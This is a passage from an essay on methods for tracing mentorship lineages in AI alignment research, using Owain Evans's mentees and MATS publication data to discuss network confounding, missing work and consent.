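| Unlearning (removing knowledge from a model) | 16 | no | Johannes Treutlein, Alex Cloud |
| Learning human preferences under uncertainty | 6 | no | David Krueger |

Nothing in the last three rows would tell a reader that these people had a mentor in common.

The second row also includes people whom Evans doesn't seem to have mentored. Emergent misalignment, which Betley, Evans and others described in a 2025 paper, occurs when training a model on one narrow bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Of the nine people named, four are neither on Evans's list of mentees nor among the co-authors on his homepage. They may have taken an idea from the group without being supervised by anyone in it.

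The review is a weak basis for tracking people over time. Its editors spent only about two hours on each entry, and they warn that a researcher's omission is little evidence of how relevant that person is. They redraw the categories every year, so someone listed under a different agenda in a new edition may be doing the same work as before. They tried sorting the papers by automated clustering, but the results were poor.

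### Tracing one lineage by hand

Evans's group is easier to trace than most because he publishes a list of the people he has mentored. Evans, in *Owain Evans*, his homepage, gave 39 names in January 2026, with the year and each person's current role. The page also lists his papers:

| First year of mentoring | Mentees | Typical subjects of joint work |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2018 | 12 | human preferences, human oversight of learning systems |
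| 2021–2022 | 4 | truthful language models |
| 2023 | 10 | situational awareness, lie detection |
| 2024 | 7 | introspection, what models infer from training data |
| 2025 | 6 | emergent misalignment, hidden signals in data |

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge that it is a model and of whether it is being tested. In April 2024, MATS said Evans had mentored more than 25 alignment researchers, mainly at FHI. This fits the list, which includes 26 people who started before 2024.

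On the page, 33 of the 39 mentees share at least one paper, report or book with Evans, so an analyst who knew only the author lists could identify at most 85% of them. Three of the other six were still MATS fellows, so their joint papers may not have come out yet. Another is Jan Hendrik Kirchner, lead author of the 2022 map of papers and posts. He was Evans's mentee the year he published that map, but a co-authorship network built from this page would not connect them.

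The 85% may be too high for mentors in general, because Evans compiled the list himself and may be more likely to remember or include people he published with.

Precision is a bigger problem. The page names 52 people who wrote with Evans between 2023 and 2025, even though it shortens at least one long author list. Only 21 of them are on his list of mentees. An analyst could instead count only people who were first author of a paper on which Evans was last. AXRP (2025), a podcast, gives an example of this order in an interview about a paper on introspection, which has mentees Felix Binder and James Chua as its first two authors and Evans as its last. (The interviewer, Daniel Filan, was himself one of Evans's mentees in 2016.)

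| Rule, applied to papers from 2023 to 2025 | People proposed | On Evans's list | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who wrote with Evans | 52 | 21 | 40% | 88% |
| First author when Evans was last | 11 | 9 | 82% | 38% |

Recall here is the share of the 24 people Evans lists as mentees in those three years that a rule finds. The second rule leaves out the position paper with the shortened author list. This rule is much more precise, but it misses everyone in the middle of an author list. Its two apparent mistakes, Mia Taylor and R. Laine, may be people Evans supervised but didn't list.

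A lineage also needs evidence that something passed from mentor to mentee, such as work the mentee continues without the mentor. Tan, a mentee in 2025, is a promising case. He co-wrote the paper on emergent misalignment with Evans, and the Shallow Review lists him without Evans under closely related work on stopping mild misbehaviour from making a model more inclined to misbehave in other ways. But all this happened within about a year, so it doesn't show that Tan's interest lasted.

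Balesni writes on his homepage that he worked with Evans as a MATS fellow and then became a founding member of Apollo Research, where he tested models for scheming and situational awareness. His first paper with Evans, *Taken out of context*, was also about situational awareness. He also highlights a paper on safety cases for AI scheming that is not on Evans's list of papers. This is fairly good evidence that he took a problem from the fellowship into a new organisation, though he and Evans kept writing together until at least 2025.

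**The next generation.** The MATS page for Evans's current group, *Truthful AI*, lists Betley, whom Evans mentored in 2024, as a second mentor. Betley was a software developer for over a decade before moving into AI safety in 2023. Krueger, a mentee from 2016, is now an assistant professor, so he probably supervises students too.

The chain also goes back a step to MIT, where CSAIL's *Former Members* lists Evans as a philosophy PhD student in a computer science group who left for Oxford in 2015. His dissertation used Bayesian models to infer people's preferences. In 2017 he published an online book on modelling agents with probabilistic programs, with two of his 2016 mentees among the co-authors. A method he used at MIT therefore seems to have reached his first mentees. The papers on emergent misalignment that Betley wrote with him show no sign of it. Although the chain of supervision from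 MIT to Betley is unbroken, the method may not have been passed on to Betley.

Some of what mentors teach may never show up in a paper's subject. *Contributing to technical research in the AI safety end game* describes one researcher's impression of Evans's approach. The post explains that simple experiments with clear results are much stronger evidence because so many forces inside a model can affect its output. A mentee could apply this preference to any subject, and a citation map would miss it.

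### How affiliations hide a fellowship

A reader of the Columbia study pointed out that fellowships use mentors from other institutions. A paper's authors may therefore list several affiliations without mentioning the programme that brought them together.

This happened with two papers from Evans's 2023 group. *Taken out of context* (2023) was their first joint paper. Their second, *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023), followed the same month and showed that language models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn that B is A. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time.

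*The Reversal Curse* has seven authors, Evans and six of his mentees. One is listed as independent, and the others give six different affiliations:

- Vanderbilt University
- New York University
- the University of Sussex
- the University of Oxford
- the UK AI Safety Institute
- Apollo Research

MATS appears only in the acknowledgments, where the authors thank it, under its earlier name SERI MATS, for "extensive support" throughout the project.

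In a network of institutions, this paper would produce 15 edges, none of them connected to MATS. Under the Columbia team's formula, each edge would have a weight of ln 2, or 0.69. Oxford would appear to have collaborated with five other institutions because one Oxford-affiliated mentor worked with fellows from elsewhere.

The affiliations listed on a paper can also postdate the work. The UK AI Safety Institute didn't exist under that name until November 2023, two months after the paper first appeared, so its listing must come from a later version and probably reflects where one of the fellows went next.

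The programmes' lists of papers, which a commenter on *What holds AI safety together?* recommended for enlarging the corpus, could partly fix this. An analyst could match these lists to the corpus and record the programme separately from the authors' institutions. Searching the acknowledgments would help with older papers, but a thank-you to a programme doesn't show which authors were fellows. One programme's list also isn't enough to find all of a mentor's mentees. Among Evans's mentees, Betley came through a different fellowship, Astra, and many earlier ones worked with him at FHI.

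The group is just as hard to identify from the mentees' later jobs. Of the 39 mentees, six were at Anthropic in January 2026, three at what was then the UK AI Security Institute, and only two at Truthful AI. A map based on employers would therefore put most of the lineage in other groups.

### Stars, chains and closed groups

Once an analyst has found a possible group, its shape can suggest what to check next.

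| Shape | Pattern | What it may mean | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | Many people link to one person but not to one another | A mentor supervises separate projects | A specialist helps many unrelated teams |
| Chain | A mentee of one person later mentors others | A research lineage is forming | Each person supervises someone, but nothing passes along |
| Closed group | Most members link to one another and few link to outsiders | The group has its own agenda or works closely together | All the links come from one paper with many authors |

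One way to tell a star from a closed group is to calculate the share of mentee pairs that have written together. It is 0 in a perfect star and 1 if every mentee has written with every other. In the invented record, M's three published mentees form three pairs, and only B and C have a joint paper, so the share is 1/3.

Evans's ten mentees from 2023 form 45 pairs. His four papers from that year put six of them in one team and three in another, while Alexander Meinke wrote only with Evans. The team of six contains 15 pairs and the team of three contains 3, so 18 of the 45 pairs (40%) wrote together. The group mixes the two shapes, with tight teams joined by one mentor.

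Another useful test is to remove the mentor from the network. Without Evans, the ten mentees split into groups of six, three and one. If they had stayed connected, that would have been some evidence of a community that no longer depended on its founder. Meinke and Balesni wrote a 2024 paper together on a benchmark for situational awareness, but Evans was also a co-author, and both mentees had gone to Apollo Research, so their new employer may explain the link.

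The group as a whole was open. Of the 52 people who wrote with Evans from 2023 to 2025, 31 aren't on his list of mentees, and several of those work at large laboratories. An analyst who looked only at *The Reversal Curse* would have found seven people who had all written with one another, and might have concluded that the group was closed.

Chains of mentorship take the longest to detect. Betley moved into AI safety in 2023 and is already a mentor, but his fellows have had little chance to publish independently. He also shares a programme page and a list of project topics with Evans, so the page can't show whether a new fellow in the group learned something from Betley, Evans or both.

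### Did the mentor shape the mentee?

If an analyst finds a clear star and the fellows' later papers are on the mentor's favourite problem, there are at least three possible explanations. The mentor may have shaped the fellows' interests. The mentor may have chosen fellows who already had those interests, or the fellows may have chosen the mentor because they shared them. Or everyone may have been following a topic that was popular at the time.

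Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, explain why a network alone can't settle this. They imagine that Joey jumps off a bridge and his friend Ian jumps too. Joey's example may have inspired Ian. They may have become friends because they both like jumping off bridges, or because they are both thrill-seekers who like roller-coasters. Or the bridge may be falling down, which gives each of them a good reason to jump.

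For a mentor and a fellow, their argument runs as follows:

1. The mentor's earlier topic is evidence of the mentor's tastes, including some that nobody has recorded.
2. People with similar tastes are more likely to work together, so the mentor's tastes are evidence of the fellow's.
3. The fellow's tastes affect the fellow's later topic.

If a mentor and fellow share a hidden similarity, the mentor's earlier topic will predict the fellow's later topic even if the mentor had no influence. Shalizi and Thomas call this similarity latent homophily. They show that an analyst can't remove its effect by adding the fellow's earlier topics to the data or a third person to the network.

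A small example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 200 people apply to a mentor who works on deception, and half are already interested in the topic. The mentor accepts 15 of the interested applicants and 5 of the others. Regardless of the fellowship, 80% of the interested applicants and 20% of the others will later publish on deception.

| Applicants | Accepted: later publish on deception | Rejected: later publish on deception |
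|---|---|---|
| Already interested | 12 of 15 (80%) | 68 of 85 (80%) |
| Not yet interested | 1 of 5 (20%) | 19 of 95 (20%) |
| All | 13 of 20 (65%) | 87 of 180 (48%) |

The mentor's apparent effect, a 17-percentage-point increase in the figure, comes entirely from whom the mentor accepted. It disappears when the analyst compares people with the same initial interest.

Real fellowships encourage this kind of selection. The MATS page for Evans's group lists its project topics, which include situational awareness and detecting deception. Applicants can read the list before applying, so those who choose the group are likely to be interested in these topics already. This is good for the projects but makes the mentor's influence harder to measure.

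It doesn't prove influence either if fellows' later work resembles the mentor's earlier work more than the mentor's later work resembles theirs. Other researchers had used a similar asymmetry between friends as evidence of influence, but Shalizi and Thomas built a simulated network with no influence in it and still found the asymmetry. It can appear when the people at the two ends of a link differ systematically and the relation between traits and behaviour varies across the network. Mentors and fellows certainly differ systematically, at least in experience.

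Recording more traits helps only if they are the right ones. In a study of how an online service spread among users of an instant messaging system, researchers matched people on 46 traits. Shalizi and Thomas praised the data but noted that an unrecorded trait could still explain some of the apparent influence.

The opposite mistake is to see natural affinity in a correlation between background and behaviour that arose because people copied their neighbours. If a few physicists happened to choose interpretability and their friends from physics copied them, a reader of the map might conclude that physicists are naturally drawn to the subject.

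Popular topics also make a mentor's influence hard to identify. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) calls this environmental confounding, where people with a tie are also exposed to the same surroundings. Fellows in one cohort read the same new papers and use the same new models. If half of all newcomers took up a subject in one year, a mentor whose fellows did the same may not have influenced their choice.

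Influence can also run from mentee to mentor, which a map with arrows only from mentor to mentee would miss. In their statement of contributions, Berglund and colleagues credit two of Evans's mentees, Balesni and Asa Cooper Stickland, with discovering the reversal curse, and Evans with managing the project and helping to write the paper. Evans may have chosen the wider problem, but his mentees' result has become part of what he offers new fellows, since MATS's page for the group now cites *The Reversal Curse* in describing a project topic.

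### What extra data could show

Shalizi and Thomas see two main ways to separate influence from the tendency of similar people to form ties. The analyst can record the traits that affect what people later work on, or the traits that affect who forms a tie with whom. A fellowship programme could record either set of traits.

Applicants could rank several research problems by interest before they see the mentors' projects. The analyst would then compare people who gave the same answers, as in the table above. For past cohorts, the analyst could infer these interests from earlier forum posts and papers, though many newcomers will have none. The ranking should cover methods and assumptions as well as problems, since a fellow may already share the mentor's interest in a problem but adopt the mentor's way of studying it during the programme.

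If a mentor in a programme accepted people based on a test score and a written application, the analyst could compare accepted and rejected applicants with similar scores and applications. This works only if the records include everything that affected the choice. If the mentor also chose people because they liked their ideas in an interview, those people would already resemble the mentor in ways the records don't show.

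Shalizi and Thomas also describe a comparison with a third person who is as similar to the fellow as the mentor is, but who can't have influenced the fellow. In a fellowship, this might be a mentor whom the fellow ranked equally but didn't work with. Suppose 30% of fellows later take up a problem from the mentor they had, and 22% take up one from the mentor they didn't have. The 22% estimates the effect of similarity and fashion, which leaves 8 percentage points for the actual mentor's influence. That 8-point estimate will be too low if the other mentor also influenced the fellow, for example through a talk to the cohort or a chat at lunch.

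**Applicants who narrowly missed a place** can be compared with fellows who narrowly got one. The two groups should be similar on average, including in ways nobody recorded, and they face the same popular topics. Suppose 18 of the 30 fellows just above the admission threshold later work on their mentor's problem, compared with 12 of the 30 applicants just below it who had applied to the same mentors. The difference is 20 percentage points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to 45, so it could be due to chance. With 100 people in each group and the same percentages, the interval would be about 6 to 34.

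No single mentor has that many borderline applicants, so a programme would have to combine mentors and cohorts. It would also have to follow the rejected applicants long enough to allow for publication delays. Some of them will find a similar mentor elsewhere, so the comparison would measure the effect of getting this mentor instead of the next best option, which may be small even if mentoring matters a great deal.

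A programme with more good applicants than places could get clearer evidence by choosing at random among those it rates equally. Chance, rather than a shared interest, would then decide who got the mentor.

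## How much work never reaches the record, and how does that change a map?

In the invented record, D never published the project done under M, and appears in the acknowledgments only because B happened to thank a friend. An analyst with only the documents can't tell whether M had one such fellow or ten. To count them, the analyst needs a separate list of who was there, such as a programme's records or a payroll.

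### Six kinds of missing work

| What is missing | Example | Will it appear if the analyst waits? |
|---|---|---|
| Work nobody wrote up | D's project | No |
| Private documents and conversation | Weekly meetings between fellows and mentors | No |
| Research kept inside a laboratory | A safety method that a company uses but never describes | Sometimes |
| Work withheld as hazardous | The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's decision not to publish most of its research | Seldom |
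| Published work that omits the mentor | Jan Hendrik Kirchner's 2022 map, which came out the year Owain Evans mentored him | No |
| Work not yet published | Most projects from the latest fellowships | Often |

Some of the best evidence of mentoring is in private documents such as reference letters, which may describe exactly what a mentor taught someone but are normally read only by the recipient. MATS asks applicants for the contact details of two referees, and about 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 cohort. If each applicant named two, the programme's files from that round contain about 4,400 links between newcomers and people who know their work. In a 2025 survey of MATS alumni, 21 people listed a reference from their mentor among the ways the programme had helped them.

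Nobody outside a laboratory can count the research it doesn't publish. A person's public record may stop when they take a job there, so a fellow could spend five years on a mentor's problem inside a company and appear on the map to have left the field. Withholding hazardous work creates similar gaps that vary by subject, so a mentor who specialises in dangerous capabilities could seem to have trained nobody.

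### How many fellows have published?

The most useful figures come from MATS's 2024 survey, which 72 early alumni answered (a 46% response rate). Of the respondents, 68% had published alignment work, most commonly a LessWrong post (45%).

The low response rate makes the 68% very uncertain. The figures imply that the survey went to about 157 people and that 49 of those who replied had published. The true share could be anywhere from 31%, if none of the 85 people who didn't reply had published, to 85%, if all of them had.

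Newer figures come from *MATS fellow selection*, a set of 31 analyses dated 10 May 2026. The pages name no author or publisher, but they are almost certainly MATS's own work, because they use its application files and mentors' evaluations of fellows and recommend changes to its next selection round. One analysis, *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, counts the fellows with at least one publication in the programme's tracker. It calls publication a narrow outcome and doesn't say whether forum posts count as publications.

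The original table has separate rows for cohorts such as 7.0 and 7.1, and counts anyone who was in several cohorts only under the latest. The numbers ending in .1 seem to be the extensions that follow the main programme. If so, the row for 7.1, where 37 of 46 fellows have a publication, covers only people who went on to an extension. Adding the rows together gives a fairer picture:

| Cohort | Main programme only | Extension | Total with a tracked publication |
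|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 of 26 | 19 of 25 | 33 of 51 (65%) |
| 6 | 26 of 42 | 31 of 33 | 57 of 75 (76%) |
| 7 | 19 of 27 | 37 of 46 | 56 of 73 (77%) |
| 8 | 10 of 21 | 47 of 75 | 57 of 96 (59%) |
| 9 | 12 of 87 | – | 12 of 87 (14%) |

(Another table on the same page gives 13 for cohort 9.)

Cohort 9 looks unproductive mainly because it is new. The analysis estimates that Cohort 9 fellows had about six months to publish, compared with about two years for those in Cohort 6.0. Fellows often finish their papers after the main programme. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* describes turning findings into publications as part of the extension, which can last up to a year.

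The 2025 survey also suggests this delay. Six of the 18 respondents from cohort 8.1 (33%) had published by the third quarter of 2025, while the tracker had a publication for 63% of that cohort by May 2026. For cohorts 7.0 and 7.1, which had had more time to publish, the two sources differ by at most five percentage points. The 8.1 sample is small, but mostly engaged and successful alumni answered the survey, so any bias should have made the early figure too high.

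Citations take longer still. MATS claimed over 150 papers and 7,400 citations in its call for applicants, *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, and over 215 publications and 17,000 citations by autumn 2026. Publications had grown by roughly 40%, while citations had more than doubled.

The older cohorts give a rough idea of how many people never appear in the record. In cohorts 5 and 6, 36 of 126 fellows (29%) had no tracked publication after about two years or more. Some will have written forum posts or gone into work that doesn't lead to papers, and a few may still publish.

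Publication delay can distort a comparison of mentors. If one mentor had ten fellows in cohort 6 and another had ten in cohort 9, then at the average rates about eight of the first mentor's fellows would have a publication by May 2026, compared with one or two of the second's. The first mentor would seem to have trained about five times as many researchers, even if the two were equally good.

### Who goes unnamed on a published paper?

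A programme list can show which fellows have no papers, but not who worked on a paper without being named as an author. *Women are credited less in science than men* (Ross, Glennon and colleagues, 2022) used university payroll records to find such people. It identified 128,859 people who worked in 9,778 research teams between 2013 and 2016, then looked for them on the teams' articles and patents from 2014 to 2016.

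Only 17% had ever been an author or inventor on one of these documents. The share was 46% among faculty, 25% among postdoctoral researchers, 19% among graduate students and 9% among research staff. It was also lower for women (12%) than for men (21%), partly because women held more junior jobs. After adjusting for job, team, time worked and other factors, women were still 13% less likely than men to be an author of any given article from their team.

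Being on the payroll doesn't mean someone contributed to every paper, and three years is a short time to publish. But in a separate survey by Ross and colleagues, 43% of women and 38% of men said they had been left off a paper's author list at some point. Many said the rules were unclear and that senior researchers often decided who qualified.

In ordinary university teams, then, a map based on author lists will show the head of a group more reliably than its other members. But in a fellowship, the paper usually comes from the fellow's own project, so the person most likely to go unnamed could be an adviser.

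### Missing papers and missing people

Losing P1 cuts M's betweenness from 4 to 0 and raises the invented network's clustering coefficient from 0.5 to 1. The coefficient rises because the only connected triples left are those inside the triangle of B, C and M, so the network looks more closely knit even though it has lost a link.

Kossinets (2006), in *Effects of missing data in social networks*, measured the effects of missing data in a real co-authorship network of 16,726 authors and 22,016 papers, drawn from condensed matter physics preprints from 1995 to 1999. Kossinets treated this network as complete, deleted a random share of the papers or authors, and compared the result with the original. Another simulation imitated a survey in which some people don't reply, and removed a link only if neither person replied. Kossinets repeated each deletion 50 times and considered an error of up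 to 10% tolerable.

| Measure | Papers missing | Authors missing | People not replying to a survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of co-authors | 14%, too low | 10%, too low | 30%, too low |
| Clustering coefficient | 25%, too high | over 50% | 35%, too low |
| Size of the largest component | 15%, too low | 8%, too low | about 30% |

Each percentage is roughly the largest loss that kept the error within 10%, followed by the direction of the error where one was clear.

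Missing authors damage a map more than missing survey replies do, because a missing author's links are all lost, while a link to someone who didn't reply can still be reported by the other person. If 30% of people don't reply, both people in a link fail to reply only 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so 91% of the links survive. Missing papers fall in between, because two people who lose one joint paper may still be linked by another.

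Missing papers made the clustering estimate too high, and missing replies made it too low. Kossinets pointed out that these errors partly cancelled out, so fixing only one could make the estimate worse.

By these standards, author lists from alignment are very incomplete. In Kossinets's study, removing 10% of authors changed the average number of co-authors by 10%, and 29% of the fellows in MATS's cohorts 5 and 6 have no tracked publication. The comparison is loose, because many of those fellows would have had only a few co-authors, so losing them would change the network less than losing a typical physicist. Kossinets also didn't measure betweenness, and deleted everything at random, which is described in the article as "a big simplification".

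### Why uneven loss is worse

Suppose 20 fellows had university mentors and 20 had laboratory mentors. If half of the 40 mentor links are missing at random, about ten remain in each group, and the comparison still holds. If instead 18 university links and two laboratory links remain, the map is still missing 20 links, but universities seem to have trained nine times as many fellows as laboratories. Collecting more papers from the same conferences would not correct this, because the laboratories' work does not appear there.

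Who is missing also matters. If B were absent from the invented network, two of the three mentor links would remain, and M would tie with A for the highest betweenness. If M were absent, only B–C and A–S would remain, and neither is a mentor link. Smith and Moody (2013, *Structural Effects of Network Sampling Coverage I*) removed people at random from 12 real networks. Smith, Moody and Morgan (2017, *Network sampling coverage II*) made central people more likely to be missing and found that the bias was worse. In alignment, the most damaging absence may be a mentor who advises many people but seldom co-authors their papers.

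Mentors are also a minority, and they mostly mentor people who are not mentors themselves. *Sampling from Social Networks with Attributes* (2017) tested artificial networks in which links tend to join different groups. In one of them, the minority should have made up close to 80% of the 100 people with the most links, but it made up only about 40% of the top 100 in a random 10% sample of the people. Snowball sampling, which adds the contacts of people already in the sample, also made the minority less visible. Seed expansion works in much the same way, so a small corpus built from seed papers could miss important mentors.

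Uneven loss of links can raise or lower a minority's ranking. *Simulating systematic bias in attributed social networks and its effect on rankings of minority nodes* (2020) found that systematic errors in the links could do either by a large amount, depending on the network and the type of error. *Minority representation and fairness in network ranking* (2025) describes one case where the direction is clear. If two groups mix evenly in reality, but links between them are more likely to go unrecorded than links within them, too few people from the smaller group will appear at the top of the ranking. This could happen to researchers at a small institute who get most of their advice from outsiders in unrecorded calls.

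A map can also miss a whole group. *Revealing biases in the sampling of ecological interaction networks* found in simulations that sampling a network module by module could leave entire modules unseen. A laboratory with a strict publication policy could be such a module. Hsieh, Ko and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Randomly Sampled Networks*, show that errors in a sampled network depend on which parts of the population are more likely to be missing, so an overall estimate of missing work isn't enough to correct a map.

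A map of alignment is therefore most likely to omit or underrepresent recent fellows, people inside laboratories, researchers working on hazardous subjects, and junior staff. If the pattern Ross and colleagues found also holds in alignment, women will be missing more often than men in the same jobs.

### Asking people

A survey can recover links that no document contains, including M→D, but it can miss some if it limits how many people a respondent can name, as many surveys do. In the physics network, where the average author had 5.7 co-authors, Kossinets found that a limit of about nine names was enough to estimate that average if a link counted when either person reported it. If both had to report it, the limit had to be about 31. The average was hard to estimate mainly because a few people had very many co-authors.

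A survey that asked mentors to name five mentees would miss most of Neel Nanda's 60 or so MATS fellows, unless the fellows named him themselves. It is safer to ask fellows to name all their mentors, since each has only a few to remember.

The analyst also has to decide how to handle people who don't reply. *A Comparison Study of Tie Non-response Treatments in Social Networks Analysis* found that leaving out incomplete cases gave the worst estimates of how many links people had when the losses weren't random. In networks of 150 and 250 people, the errors were unacceptable. Statistical methods that fill in the missing links did much better. They are reasonable for estimating an average, but the analyst shouldn't draw the filled-in links on a map of named people, because each one is a guess about a real relationship.

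Interviews can establish what passed from mentor to mentee, which a list of names can't, but they are slow. Interviewing each of the field's estimated 1,100 full-time equivalents for half an hour would take 550 hours, not counting the time to check the answers. People may also misremember a relationship, and a famous mentor is probably easier to remember than the postdoctoral researcher who answered most of the questions. An analyst could instead interview a random sample of fellows and use the results to estimate how many links the documents miss.

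### Using programme records

Programme records don't depend on anyone's memory. MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, so its private records should include nearly all of these formal mentor links, whether or not they led to a paper. They won't include informal advisers.

The public records are less complete. MATS's page for *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) lists two of the paper's 11 authors as fellows, which identifies the mentees, but doesn't show which of the other nine, if any, mentored them.

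Combining records can also lose people. According to MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*, the publication analysis at first dropped everyone with a gap in their application data, which removed most of the fellows in three cohorts. The analysts then filled the gaps with averages. Anyone who joins a programme list to a publication database should report how many people they lost at each step.

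### Waiting, and testing a map by deletion

The simplest way to account for publication delay is to include only people who finished their fellowship at least two years ago. A map drawn in October 2026 would then exclude anyone who finished after October 2024. This works for studying which mentors' fellows go on to publish, but not for mapping the field as it is now. A compromise is to compare mentors only within the same cohort, so that their fellows have had equal time to publish.

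An analyst can also test how much a result depends on particular papers by removing them and recalculating. Here is what happens to the two highest betweenness scores in the invented record:

| Paper removed | M's score | A's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 |
| P1 | 0 | 0 |
| P2 | 0 | 1 |
| P3 | 2 | 0 |
| P4 | 4 | 3 |

M stays ahead of A in only two of the four tests, so M's first place is fragile.

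In a large network, the analyst would delete, for example, 10% of the papers at random, recalculate every score, and repeat this 1,000 times. A mentor who stays in the top ten in 950 runs has a fairly stable position, but one who stays there in only 400 shouldn't be described as one of the ten most central people in the field. The analyst can then delete larger shares of the papers. *On the sensitivity of centrality metrics* describes an early test that kept 80% of the people in a network, then 70%, and so on down to about 10%. The number of links pointing to a person stayed closely correlated with its original value, while the number pointing away from them became unreliable sooner. This suggests that in an acknowledgment network, people who receive many thanks are easier to identify than people who give many.

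Deleting papers at random shows only how random loss would affect the map. A better test would copy the pattern of loss the analyst suspects, for example by deleting half of one laboratory's papers and none of anyone else's. *Constructing, conducting and interpreting animal social network analysis*, a guide for biologists, makes a similar point about brightly coloured animals, which observers notice more often. It suggests that such bias may matter more than missing individuals, and gives no method except simulation for estimating how well a partial network represents the whole.

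Deletion takes little beyond computing time, but it can't reveal people who were never in the data, such as D. Kossinets therefore also suggested collecting links from outside the original boundary to see whether the results change. An analyst with a map of conference papers could add one year of forum posts, or one programme's list of fellows. If the leading mentors are then different, the original map was too narrow.

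### Consent and private ties

Most of these remedies reveal relationships that the people involved never made public. D may not want future employers to know about a fellowship that produced no paper. A link between a fellow and a laboratory researcher could expose a confidential project. The referees in MATS's files agreed to help with an application, not to appear on a map of the field.

A mentor link involves two people, and one can't consent for the other. If 70% of people reply to a survey and agree to publication, and their decisions are independent, both people will agree for only 49% of links (0.7 × 0.7). Publishing a link when either person agrees would raise this to 91%, but many of the extra links would expose someone who had refused or never replied. For private links, the analyst should accept the lower figure.

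Removing names from a map doesn't make the people on it anonymous. A node with about 60 MATS fellows attached to it would obviously be Nanda, and anyone who recognised him could start to identify the fellows from their joint papers. *MATS fellow selection* used data without names or other personal details, but kept an identifier for each person to match applications to later publications. This kind of work needs such identifiers, and whoever holds the key can trace them back to people.

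Even a table of percentages can reveal individual answers when a group is small. The 2025 alumni survey results show four respondents from cohort 5.1, with 100% reporting a publication and 100% reporting funding after the programme. Anyone who knows that a particular person from that cohort responded also knows that person's answers to both questions. A common precaution is to combine groups until each has at least, say, ten people.

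An analyst can answer many questions without publishing the private links. A programme could report that a group of mentors supervised 40 fellows, of whom 12 have no public work, without naming anyone. Outsiders couldn't check these figures, but the programme could let an independent researcher examine the records under a confidentiality agreement.

Consent can also make the remaining gaps uneven, because people who fell out with their mentor, or whose employer forbids them to discuss their work, are probably the least likely to agree. The analyst should therefore report refusals by cohort and type of employer wherever the groups are large enough, so that readers can see where the map is still incomplete.
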